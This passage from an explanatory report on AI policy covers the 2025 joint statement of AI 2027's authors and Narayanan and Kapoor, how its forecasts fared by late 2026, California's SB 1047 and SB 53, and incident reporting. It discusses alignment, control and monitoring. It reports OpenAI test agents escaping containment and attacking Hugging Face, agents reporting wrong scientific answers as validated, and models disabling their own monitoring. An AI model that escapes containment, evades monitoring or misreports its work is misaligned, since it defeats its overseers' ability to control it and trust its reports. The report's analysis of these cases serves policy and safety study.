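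Under the same point, all six forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that early that year the world would still look basically as it did in 2025, with most people in work and AI unable to discover new science independently. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who wrote AI 2027, agreed "only barely". By the time they signed, their median dates for strong AGI had moved two to four years toward the skeptics' view since they published their scenario in April 2025. Kokotajlo's had moved from 2028 to 2030, Larsen's from 2031 to 2033 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

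Finally, both sides agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet. The AI 2027 team considers this a minimum that AI will quickly pass. Despite their reputation as skeptics, Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could eventually automate most mental work, as machines took over most physical work, and leave people to control the AI and decide how to use it.

Some of these forecasts are worded so weakly that hardly any outcome could prove the authors wrong, such as that benchmarks will "possibly" saturate or that a botched flight booking "would not surprise" anyone. They made much firmer forecasts about the date of strong AGI, new science, how much AI would speed up research, and how independently it would work.

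### What they ask, and of whom

The authors present the policy points as sensible whichever future arrives.

| Point | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Alignment is unsolved | Research funders, AI developers and everyone who uses AI | Invest in alignment research; build controls that work without it; treat every system as possibly misaligned |
| 7. AI must not control critical systems | The authors name nobody | Keep current AI from running data centers, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions on its own |
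| 8. Transparency, auditing and reporting | Frontier developers, independent auditors and, by implication, legislators | Disclose safety measures and explain why a system is safe; audit it during and after training; protect whistleblowers and outside researchers |
| 9. Government capacity | Governments | Hire technical experts, follow the industry, evaluate models and coordinate defenses |
| 10. Diffusion is generally good | Governments and others | Help useful AI spread through the economy |
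| 11. No secret intelligence explosion | Frontier developers and governments | Publish information about new capabilities, controls and incidents quickly; watch for rapid hidden progress |

Auditing during training matters because companies often use a new model for their own research before they release it, so an audit that starts at release may come months after that use began.

Governments should coordinate defenses because a developer cannot carry out all of them itself. If a new model can find a flaw in software that thousands of hospitals use, the model's developer can warn the hospitals but cannot repair their computers. The authors do not want "ramming AI into everything as fast as possible", but they expect wider use to bring benefits, reveal AI's weaknesses and help defenders prepare for cyberattacks.

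The word "current" matters in the point about critical systems. In a note, the AI 2027 team says that it may make sense to hand important decisions to AI someday, once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or adequately controlled, but that nobody is close to this. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to go on deciding how AI is used. So the side that fears AI more is also the one that leaves open giving it more authority. If AI will soon be better than people at everything, permanently refusing to rely on it would have serious drawbacks, whereas someone who expects AI to remain a tool has no reason to consider the question.

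The last point covers the deepest disagreement, over recursive self-improvement. OpenAI and Anthropic openly plan to automate their own research. "AI 2027" predicts that this will cause an explosion of new abilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect obstacles such as a lack of real-world data to hold it back.

Toner and colleagues explain what this dispute depends on. Once AI has fully automated AI research, a company might want it to design drugs. If the system can learn the field from a few examples and test its ideas in simulation, it could have a large effect quickly. If it needs huge amounts of data and has to wait for each laboratory experiment before designing the next, governments will have time to act. Workshop participants disagreed about which is more likely.

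All six authors think such an acceleration would be dangerous if it happened in secret. They want companies to tell the public quickly about the latest capabilities, the rules they try to instill in their models, their methods of control, and safety incidents.

### How much to rely on alignment

The authors agree on more about alignment than their earlier disagreements suggested. They all think AI systems will stay misaligned on the current path, often in ways that tests miss. They support research to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, understand what happens inside the network, supervise work that people cannot easily check, and learn how training carries over to new situations. They all say alignment should not be the last or only defense.

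Narayanan and Kapoor treat alignment as one useful defense among several, even for far more capable AI. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen agree about weaker systems but think alignment will be indispensable for strong AGI.

The chance of disaster from an AI system is the chance that it is misaligned, multiplied by the chance that its controls fail if it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first is 20% and the second is 5%. The risk is then 1%, and halving either number halves it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, better AI will also improve the controls, so the second number can stay low. If "AI 2027" is right, the second number will climb toward 100% as the system learns to defeat its controls. The risk would then approach 20%, and only better alignment could reduce it.

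Nobody can measure the second number for a system that does not yet exist. The Hugging Face attack supports the authors' shared warning about relying on a single defense, but it does not show whether better controls would hold against much stronger systems.

The two views lead to different priorities even where everyone supports both kinds of work. A company with 100 safety engineers has to decide how many should restrict and monitor its agents and how many should study why the agents misbehave. The joint statement doesn't suggest a split. If alignment is indispensable for strong AGI, researchers have to solve it before strong AGI arrives, so the work is urgent if strong AGI is coming soon. If that research falls behind, the AI 2027 authors can't rely on controls they expect to fail, so they have to ask companies not to build the system yet.

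### How deep the agreement goes

The camps agree most closely on government expertise. Neither can be sure how AI will develop, so both want officials who can find out. Both also want to keep today's AI away from nuclear weapons because they consider it unreliable and possibly misaligned.

Elsewhere the two sides want the same measure for different reasons. AI 2027 treats technical controls as a way to gain time until alignment works, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect controls to remain a main defense. Both sides want companies to report more, but people who worry about an intelligence explosion most need to know about the models a company uses internally, while people who think the risk comes from deployment most need to know what happens to customers, patients and job applicants after release. The two sides could therefore support the same transparency law but disagree about what companies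 should have to report.

The joint statement shows the most agreement on gathering information and the least on how to act on it. Some of the agreed points leave the policy response open. For example, the statement does not specify whether a company may continue training a model if an independent auditor finds, halfway through, that the model is deceiving its testers. It also calls on governments to look out for a secret intelligence explosion but does not specify what they should do if they find one.

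According to Toner and colleagues, workshop participants generally favored more transparency but disagreed about whether to require it, and whether companies should inform the public or only the government. Some who had worked in government liked how freely companies already shared information. A strict legal duty could make companies more guarded, because lawyers would check every disclosure.

### The forecasts after one year

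The forecast about benchmarks looks accurate so far. By late 2026, AI had largely solved many of the tests that were hard in 2025, and the best models also beat people on some new ones. *FlowBench* (2026) tests spatial judgment, including how movement changes a scene. GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of the questions about relations between objects, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions about whether objects lie within a certain distance, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. The people and the models answered different subsets of the questions, so their scores are only roughly comparable.

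The forecast about new science has been the least accurate. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Mukunda (2026) notes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* that only three years earlier the company was saying its models were good at grade-school math. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

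One could defend the forecast by stressing the word "independently". VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that people still choose the problems, supply the first strategies and make sense of the results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to such defenses. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have named two signs that it was time to panic: AI agents that break out of containment and hack websites together, and AI that solves Millennium Prize problems. Both have now happened, and he criticizes people who respond by choosing a new sign.

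Aaronson is right about mathematics. The authors were forecasting early 2029, and AI reached these results more than two years earlier. A person suggested where to start, but that is weak evidence about how powerful AI has become.

The evidence from other sciences is more mixed. *Unsatz* (2026) tests whether AI agents can model an unfamiliar system without being told the form of its equations. The two best agents, GPT and Claude, together solved 86 of their 160 cases, and the two weakest, Gemini and Kimi, solved 34 of 160. In most of the failures, the agent's model of the system made poor predictions.

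One of the failures resembles the imagined flight booking. In a spectroscopy task, Claude, Kimi and DeepSeek all started with programs that ignored the four experimental settings. Claude tried a small example, found the mistake and fixed it. Kimi attributed the problem to the fitting software, DeepSeek substituted its own formula, and both submitted wrong answers that they reported as validated.

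Basic failures, such as submitting nothing or leaving out one of the measured quantities, were rare in *Unsatz*. GPT and Claude ended 1 of their 160 attempts this way, and Gemini and Kimi ended 9 of 160. This gives only limited support to the forecast that AI would continue to fail at mundane tasks. Results from a scientific test may not apply to tasks like booking a flight, and Mowshowitz reports that shopping by AI agents is rising rapidly. People may be finding agents useful well before they are dependable.

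The forecast of a modest research speed-up also looks doubtful. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is a doubling of its pace plausibly caused by AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that she thinks the company has already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

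The six authors never said how much acceleration would count as dramatic. By Amdahl's law, AI could double the pace of research by doing just over half the work extremely fast, and the work left to people would still limit further gains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no such bottlenecks. METR's observation is worrying but not conclusive, because a bottleneck may not be noticeable until other parts of the process speed up enough to be limited by it.

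Anthropic also published a chart of how much of its research work AI does, and the two camps drew opposite conclusions from what appears to be the same data. The CSET workshop had predicted this kind of impasse. Narayanan wrote in September that the chart did not imply an intelligence explosion was close. He noted that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers, and it is unclear whether their users get much better software. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extrapolated the chart's trends and projected that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers in late 2027.

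The AI 2027 team has abandoned the shared date for strong AGI. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised that figure to 75%. That August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts only slightly earlier.

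Lifland and colleagues changed their minds because of METR's report. They calculated from it that AI was making research go 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of their scenario. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of such a speed-up by November was less than 4%. By November 10, they all expected AI better than any human AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Such AI is close to what the joint statement called strong AGI.

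They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. Their forecasts have moved both earlier and later within two years, so the new dates could change again. But the statement's authors can no longer claim to agree about the rest of the decade.

### Whether the policy agreement survives

Most of the policy points do not depend on the forecasts. A government that expects strong AGI in 2028 needs technical experts at least as much as one that expects it in 2060, and whistleblowers need legal protection in either case.

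These measures no longer seem sufficient, even for now. In 2025 even Kokotajlo's median forecast left about five years before strong AGI, so both camps could treat audits and government hiring as a reasonable start. Lifland and colleagues now call it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, because companies are not on track to align the systems they may build next year. The eleven points do not include a slowdown, and the camps' shared forecasts had let them postpone arguing about one.

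Narayanan does not share the urgency. In his July 2026 keynote, he said people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but he was "not particularly losing sleep over it". He spoke before METR's report came out, but his reasons concern obstacles outside the laboratory, which METR did not test for the report.

People with different forecasts can still agree about the danger. In November Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher whose median date for full automation is 2040. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that either number justified serious planning, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a treaty might be necessary. But Erdil's 20% is still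 a substantial probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor could not reach the same conclusion from such an estimate because they reject these estimates as a basis for policy.

METR's report was also a first test of the authors' call for openness. Anthropic let outsiders investigate and publish their main estimate, so this acceleration was not secret. But the company justified the redactions that trouble Salvaggio by saying the evidence might help competitors develop similar techniques. The authors had not addressed the problem that evidence a company has found a way to speed up AI research may also show its rivals how to do the same. Safety advocates have as much reason to worry about that as Anthropic does. One option from the CSET workshop would help with this, which is for companies to give the details to the government and a more general account to the public.

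The two camps now agree more on policy toward recursive self-improvement, even though their forecasts about it have diverged. In his September note, Narayanan argued that people don't have to check every task, but they need enough points in the process where they can exercise control. "Full" recursive self-improvement, with no people in the loop, could destroy that control. He considers it a more important and practical target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. His position goes well beyond the joint statement, which asked governments only to watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

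A ban on fully closed loops could appeal to both camps, since Narayanan expects people to remain necessary anyway and Lifland and colleagues expect the loop to close soon. They would still disagree about what the ban should cover. For example, a company might let AI agents propose, run and judge all its experiments, while a human committee approves each new model before training begins. Narayanan might accept this if the committee understood the work well enough to refuse. Lifland and colleagues would want the company to stop automating earlier, because a committee that depends on misaligned agents to explain their research may approve a model it should have refused.

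## California's two AI safety bills and the case for transparency

California made some transparency compulsory six weeks before the joint statement called for more of it. State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the law, SB 53, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required AI developers to take steps to prevent a disaster, and it divided the two camps. SB 53, which mainly requires developers to disclose which steps they have chosen to take, drew much less opposition.

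Legislators' votes changed less between the two bills than the lobbying did. SB 1047 passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* lists final votes for SB 53 of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate. But The New Republic reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz lobbied against SB 1047, and eight members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047 and later advised the Trump White House, called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*.

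### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations.

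Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol detailed enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The developer could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

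To enforce these duties, the bill would also have required developers to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and a senior officer to sign an annual statement of compliance. The attorney general could have sued for damages and asked a court to order a company to stop violating the law. The maximum penalty for a violation that hurt someone, damaged property or threatened public safety would have been 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and 30% for later violations. A company that had spent $1 billion on that computation could have owed $100 million for a first violation.

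Open-weight models were a particular difficulty for the bill. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so it did not cover copies that other people had already downloaded. But the duty of reasonable care also extended to many modified copies. If someone had removed a published model's safeguards and used it to plan an attack, a court could have asked whether the developer had done enough to prevent this, even though it no longer controlled that copy. The bill therefore made open release riskier for companies without forbidding it, and skeptics who see open models as a protection against concentrated power had reason to object.

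### The skeptics' objection

Narayanan and Kapoor write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the fight over SB 1047 brought the skeptics together. A likely reason is that the bill turned an argument about forecasts into a proposal to restrict what people could do. Researchers who thought the catastrophe scenarios were far-fetched could ignore them when they appeared only in papers, but once a legislature was about to act on those scenarios, these researchers shared an interest with start-up founders and open-source programmers.

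Some opponents of the bill were companies protecting their own interests. Many scholars who opposed it relied on the principle behind the essay's value pluralism test, which is that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

SB 1047 depended on at least two such beliefs. One was that the amount of computation used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous it is. The other was that a developer can judge in advance what other people might do with a general-purpose model and take reasonable precautions. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers often cannot do this, because the risk depends on how and where people use the model. The same model can write an appeal for a charity or for a fraudster, and its developer may be unable to tell which of them is using it.

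Taken literally, the objection would rule out existing regulation of emissions and medicines, because reasonable people dispute climate forecasts and the safety of drugs. It makes more sense as a demand for evidence that a company has to answer regardless of its beliefs. If a drug has killed patients, for example, the government can point to the deaths. In 2024 nobody could point to a disaster that a frontier model had caused. The case for SB 1047 relied heavily on expert opinion about the future, which is the kind of evidence Narayanan and Kapoor trust least.

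The bill was also milder than a licensing system, because developers did not need permission to train a model. Its standard of "reasonable care" is one that courts already apply to drivers and manufacturers, and it excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere. Mowshowitz writes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill would mainly have required anyone who spends $100 million on a model to create, publish and follow a safety protocol of their own choosing. The skeptics' objection is much stronger against the bill's ban on risky releases than against this requirement.

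Newsom gave different reasons for his veto. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That argument favors regulating more models, but the skeptics wanted the state to restrict fewer. He also wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, which is closer to the skeptics' position.

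### From the veto to SB 53

Newsom asked a group of academics for that analysis. They wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would design their own safety practices, since they have most of the expertise, but would have to disclose the evidence and let others check it. Rishi Bommasani, one of the lead writers, later co-founded STABL with Narayanan and Kapoor.

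In July 2025 Wiener rewrote SB 53 to follow these recommendations. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a draft required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. They also removed a provision letting the attorney general update the law's definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The table compares the two bills, using the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

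| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning |
| Who has the main duties | Any developer of such a model | Developers with annual revenue over $500 million |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
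| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | The company sets its own standard, publishes it and must follow it |
| Release of a risky model | Illegal if the risk is unreasonable | Legal, with a published summary of the risk assessment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | No requirement, but the company must describe its use of outside assessors |
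| Maximum penalty | 10% of training computation cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |

The revenue threshold exempts some developers of very large models from SB 53's main duties. A start-up that raised $2 billion and trained a record-breaking model, but had no sales yet, would have had every duty in SB 1047. Under SB 53 it must report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but when it releases the model it need only publish basic facts such as the supported languages and intended uses. The threshold spares small businesses paperwork, though a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. It also does not address Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, since SB 53 places its main duties on fewer companies.

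For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's sales. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that much of SB 53 turns into law what the companies already claimed to do. They therefore had little to change, which probably explains why the bill met less resistance than SB 1047.

One important change in SB 53 is that a company breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. But penalizing only broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less, and they can rewrite their frameworks as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED reports, citing the safety group Future of Life Institute, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

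### Who can blow the whistle

Both camps support whistleblower protection without reservation, but SB 53's new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. SB 1047 covered employees in general, along with contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on those risks. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes the narrower scope to late amendments.

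Suppose an engineer who maintains a company's databases discovers that a new model has behaved dangerously and that her managers are using it anyway. If this breaks the law, California's general whistleblower statute protects her for reporting it. If it doesn't, SB 53 won't help her, because it covers only employees whose job is managing risk. SB 1047 would have protected her for reporting an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company was complying with every law. This difference matters because few laws set safety standards for frontier AI.

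Employees who do qualify get strong protection. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates. If an employee goes to court over a punishment, they have to show that the report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway.

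The new protections cover only catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 itself, so skeptics have their own reason to find them too narrow. A worker who discovers that a hiring model rejects older applicants, for example, has to rely on other laws.

### What each camp wants companies to disclose

The 2025 essay recommends transparency from developers of "high-stakes" AI systems, which are often not the largest. Training Epic's faulty sepsis tool took a tiny fraction of SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so the law would not have required Epic to publish the tool's error rate. A hospital choosing software would want to know that rate, even if its omission would not bother someone worried about superintelligence.

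In 2023, Kapoor and other academics also launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores big developers out of 100 on what they disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. In the December 2025 edition, Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues found that the average score had fallen to about 40, from 58 the year before, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the researchers had revised their questions. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happened after release. SB 53 requires little disclosure on any of these, although another California law makes developers post documentation about their training data.

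Narayanan co-wrote *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* with Bommasani and 18 others, and Science published it in July 2025. The paper argues that governments should base AI policy on evidence and also use policy to produce evidence, for example by requiring companies to share safety information and by monitoring harm after release. Transparency can therefore inform legislatures as well as customers, because a legislature can use what it learns from one law to decide whether it needs another.

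Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI 2027 group wrote the safety side's clearest proposal with Ball. Kokotajlo had supported SB 1047 and Ball had opposed it. In October 2024, within weeks of the veto, they published *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* in Time. They wanted companies to tell the public when a model under development reaches a major new capability, publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, publish their arguments that a model is safe, and let employees report problems without retaliation.

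SB 53 meets these requests only in part. It protects some whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, though not a full argument for safety. It does not require them to publish a model's intended goals and principles. For capabilities that emerge before release, it requires only that large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. A similar option from the CSET workshop would give the government the details and everyone else a general account, but under SB 53 the government also receives only a summary.

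Kokotajlo's requests mostly concern models still in the laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor care more about what happens after release. SB 53 covers only catastrophic risks, which is closer to what Kokotajlo wants, but most of the public disclosures it requires come when a company releases a model.

### What a safety framework reveals

For example, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and during development for one that reaches Critical.

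Readers also learn that an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. The framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly.

These details are useful to a critic or a legislator. But the framework has no fixed passing score for placing a model below a threshold, so the decision depends largely on the judgment of people whose discussions stay private. SB 53 also lets a company redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must explain the redactions where it can and keep the full text for five years. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general read the full safety protocol on request.

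The 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed the limits of judging a company's safety by its framework. KQED reports that OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. Its agents then found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected their isolated test environment to the outside. A reader of OpenAI's framework would have known that the company took cyberattacks seriously, but not whether it could contain a test of them.

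Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research later published a detailed account of the agents' behavior. But OpenAI had them agree not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it had responded, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Even after the attack, the public could not tell how well the company had kept its written commitments.

### The laws in December 2026

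Two other states have followed California. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in December 2025. The act first differed considerably from SB 53, but an amendment signed in March 2026 brought the two into line, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The act exempts universities doing research and applies only to models developed or operated at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that the New York requirement could help the act in court, because federal judges can strike down state laws that interfere too much with business in other states.

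Illinois went further by requiring audits, which California failed to enact when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and again when legislators cut them from SB 53. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but companies need not publish a framework or undergo audits until a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects the three states' rules to influence the whole country, since companies will probably follow the strictest common standard rather than run a separate system for each state.

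The federal government could still override California's AI laws, which is called pre-emption. SB 53 gives way to federal law under its own terms. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), President Trump has issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI, and a Justice Department task force is targeting California's laws. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 was still in force in mid-November.

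Members of Congress have drafted such acts. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed to pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a national standard for transparency, incident reporting, risk assessments and independent audits. On that description, it would require more than SB 53 in at least one respect.

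Both camps have reasons to be wary of federal pre-emption. Narayanan and Kapoor favor having several regulators, and a single federal rule would reduce their number. Safety advocates would fear that Congress might pass a weak law that blocks stronger state laws. A strong federal law would satisfy most safety advocates but would not address the skeptics' concern. Wiener has offered SB 53 as a good national standard, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that it lacks a systematic way to check whether companies comply.

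The first year of SB 53 supports that criticism. At a hearing in August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying. State officials said the Hugging Face attack had not met the law's threshold for a report. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the attack. Even if OpenAI did not have to report it, he could examine whether the company had followed its own framework, which by law has to address models that evade oversight inside the company. That would test whether the state can enforce the requirement that companies follow the frameworks they publish.

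California has begun to build the system of auditors it earlier left out. Under one new law, SB 813, the government approves auditors whom companies may choose to hire. Another, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by November 16, policies on mandatory outside checks, wider incident reporting and kill switches. Two years earlier he had vetoed a bill with versions of all three.

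### Whether transparency prevents anything

A company can comply with SB 53 and still cause a catastrophe. It could publish a weak safety plan, follow it and release a dangerous model. Newsom, who signed the law, said it "does a little, not enough."

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) answer that disclosure makes better laws possible later. They say that legislators who act too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence about the risks while companies continue their work. Ball, one of the report's advisers, has since joined OpenAI.

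Their reply also addresses the skeptics' main objection to SB 1047. A legislator who wants to restrict a model could cite the developer's own risk assessment instead of a forecast about superintelligence. The company could hardly dismiss that evidence as a controversial belief, since its own staff produced it. Transparency would give safety advocates a way to justify stronger measures to people who do not share their fears.

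Something like this happened in 2026. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had once opposed the bill, made this request after the Hugging Face attack. Newsom's order on kill switches and outside checks followed within a month. One real incident seems to have changed more minds than years of warnings had. But the incident supports the theory behind SB 53 better than the law itself. The public learned of the attack because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and OpenAI chose to explain it, and SB 53 had not required either company to disclose anything.

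Wiener believes his first bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Its duties to secure the model and to be able to shut it down applied during testing, although its ban on risky releases did not. Annual audits might have led someone to question why a hacking test had any route to the internet, but they would probably not have found the flaw that the agents used, since nobody knew about it. A former OpenAI employee made the more modest claim to Mission Local that the bill would have put state AI policy about two years ahead.

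Evidence may also fail to produce agreement. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said after the attack that they did not regret doing so, and Khanna still prefers federal regulation. The 2025 essay recommends that policymakers tell researchers what kinds of evidence they would find useful. California could go further and decide in advance what a finding would lead to. For example, a law could require a company to stop using any model that disables its own monitoring outside a test, until an independent auditor approves its return. A skeptic could accept this because it restricts nobody until something has gone wrong, and a safety advocate wouldn't have to win the argument again during an emergency to get a restriction.

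The remaining difficulty is that laws take time to come into force. Moses notes that most California bills take effect the January after they pass, and that moving faster usually requires a two-thirds vote or emergency powers. Illinois will not require audits until 2028. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace of change, legislators have time to collect several years of disclosures and then decide which restrictions the evidence supports. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI to outperform every human AI researcher in 2027. On their forecast, developers could build such AI before the first compulsory audit.

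## Incident reporting and legal protection for outside researchers

Incident reporting is a way to find out what has gone wrong, while a company's safety framework describes what the company expects to go wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor include incident reporting among their no-regret policies and use the medical term for it, "adverse event reporting". In medicine, an adverse event is harm that follows a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. They also want the law to protect outside researchers, who often find failures that a company has missed or kept quiet.

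### What news reports miss

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how criminals and other hostile actors actually use AI. They consider the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, valuable. But it only partly fills the gap, because its entries come from news reports and journalists prefer stories that are new, shocking or easy to tell.

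Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use AI in 1,000 frauds in a year, and that AI agents escape from 10 laboratory tests. If journalists cover 1% of the frauds and 80% of the escapes, the database will contain 10 frauds and 8 escapes. A legislator who consults it will think the two problems are about equally common, when the frauds are a hundred times as common as the escapes.

Even the best-known AI incident of 2026 reached the public collections this way. The AI Incident Database entry on the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, links to articles in the Guardian, Reuters and Wired. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a similar monitor, is an AI-generated summary from the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. Readers can learn from both entries that the attack happened, but neither draws on internal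 company records.

Ordinary fraud is harder to count. Someone who loses their savings to a cloned voice may never learn that the voice was artificial, and the police may have no reason to ask. The company whose model produced the voice might find the evidence in its logs, but it usually has no duty to check them.

### How medicine and aviation collect reports

In the United States, a company that makes medical devices has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration that its product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. For example, if a malfunction sets an infusion pump to ten times the right dose and a nurse notices in time, the manufacturer still has to report it. The deadline is five working days if the company needs to act to prevent an unreasonable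 risk of substantial harm. Hospitals must also report deaths, while doctors and patients may report problems voluntarily. The agency publishes most device reports in a searchable database, without patients' names.

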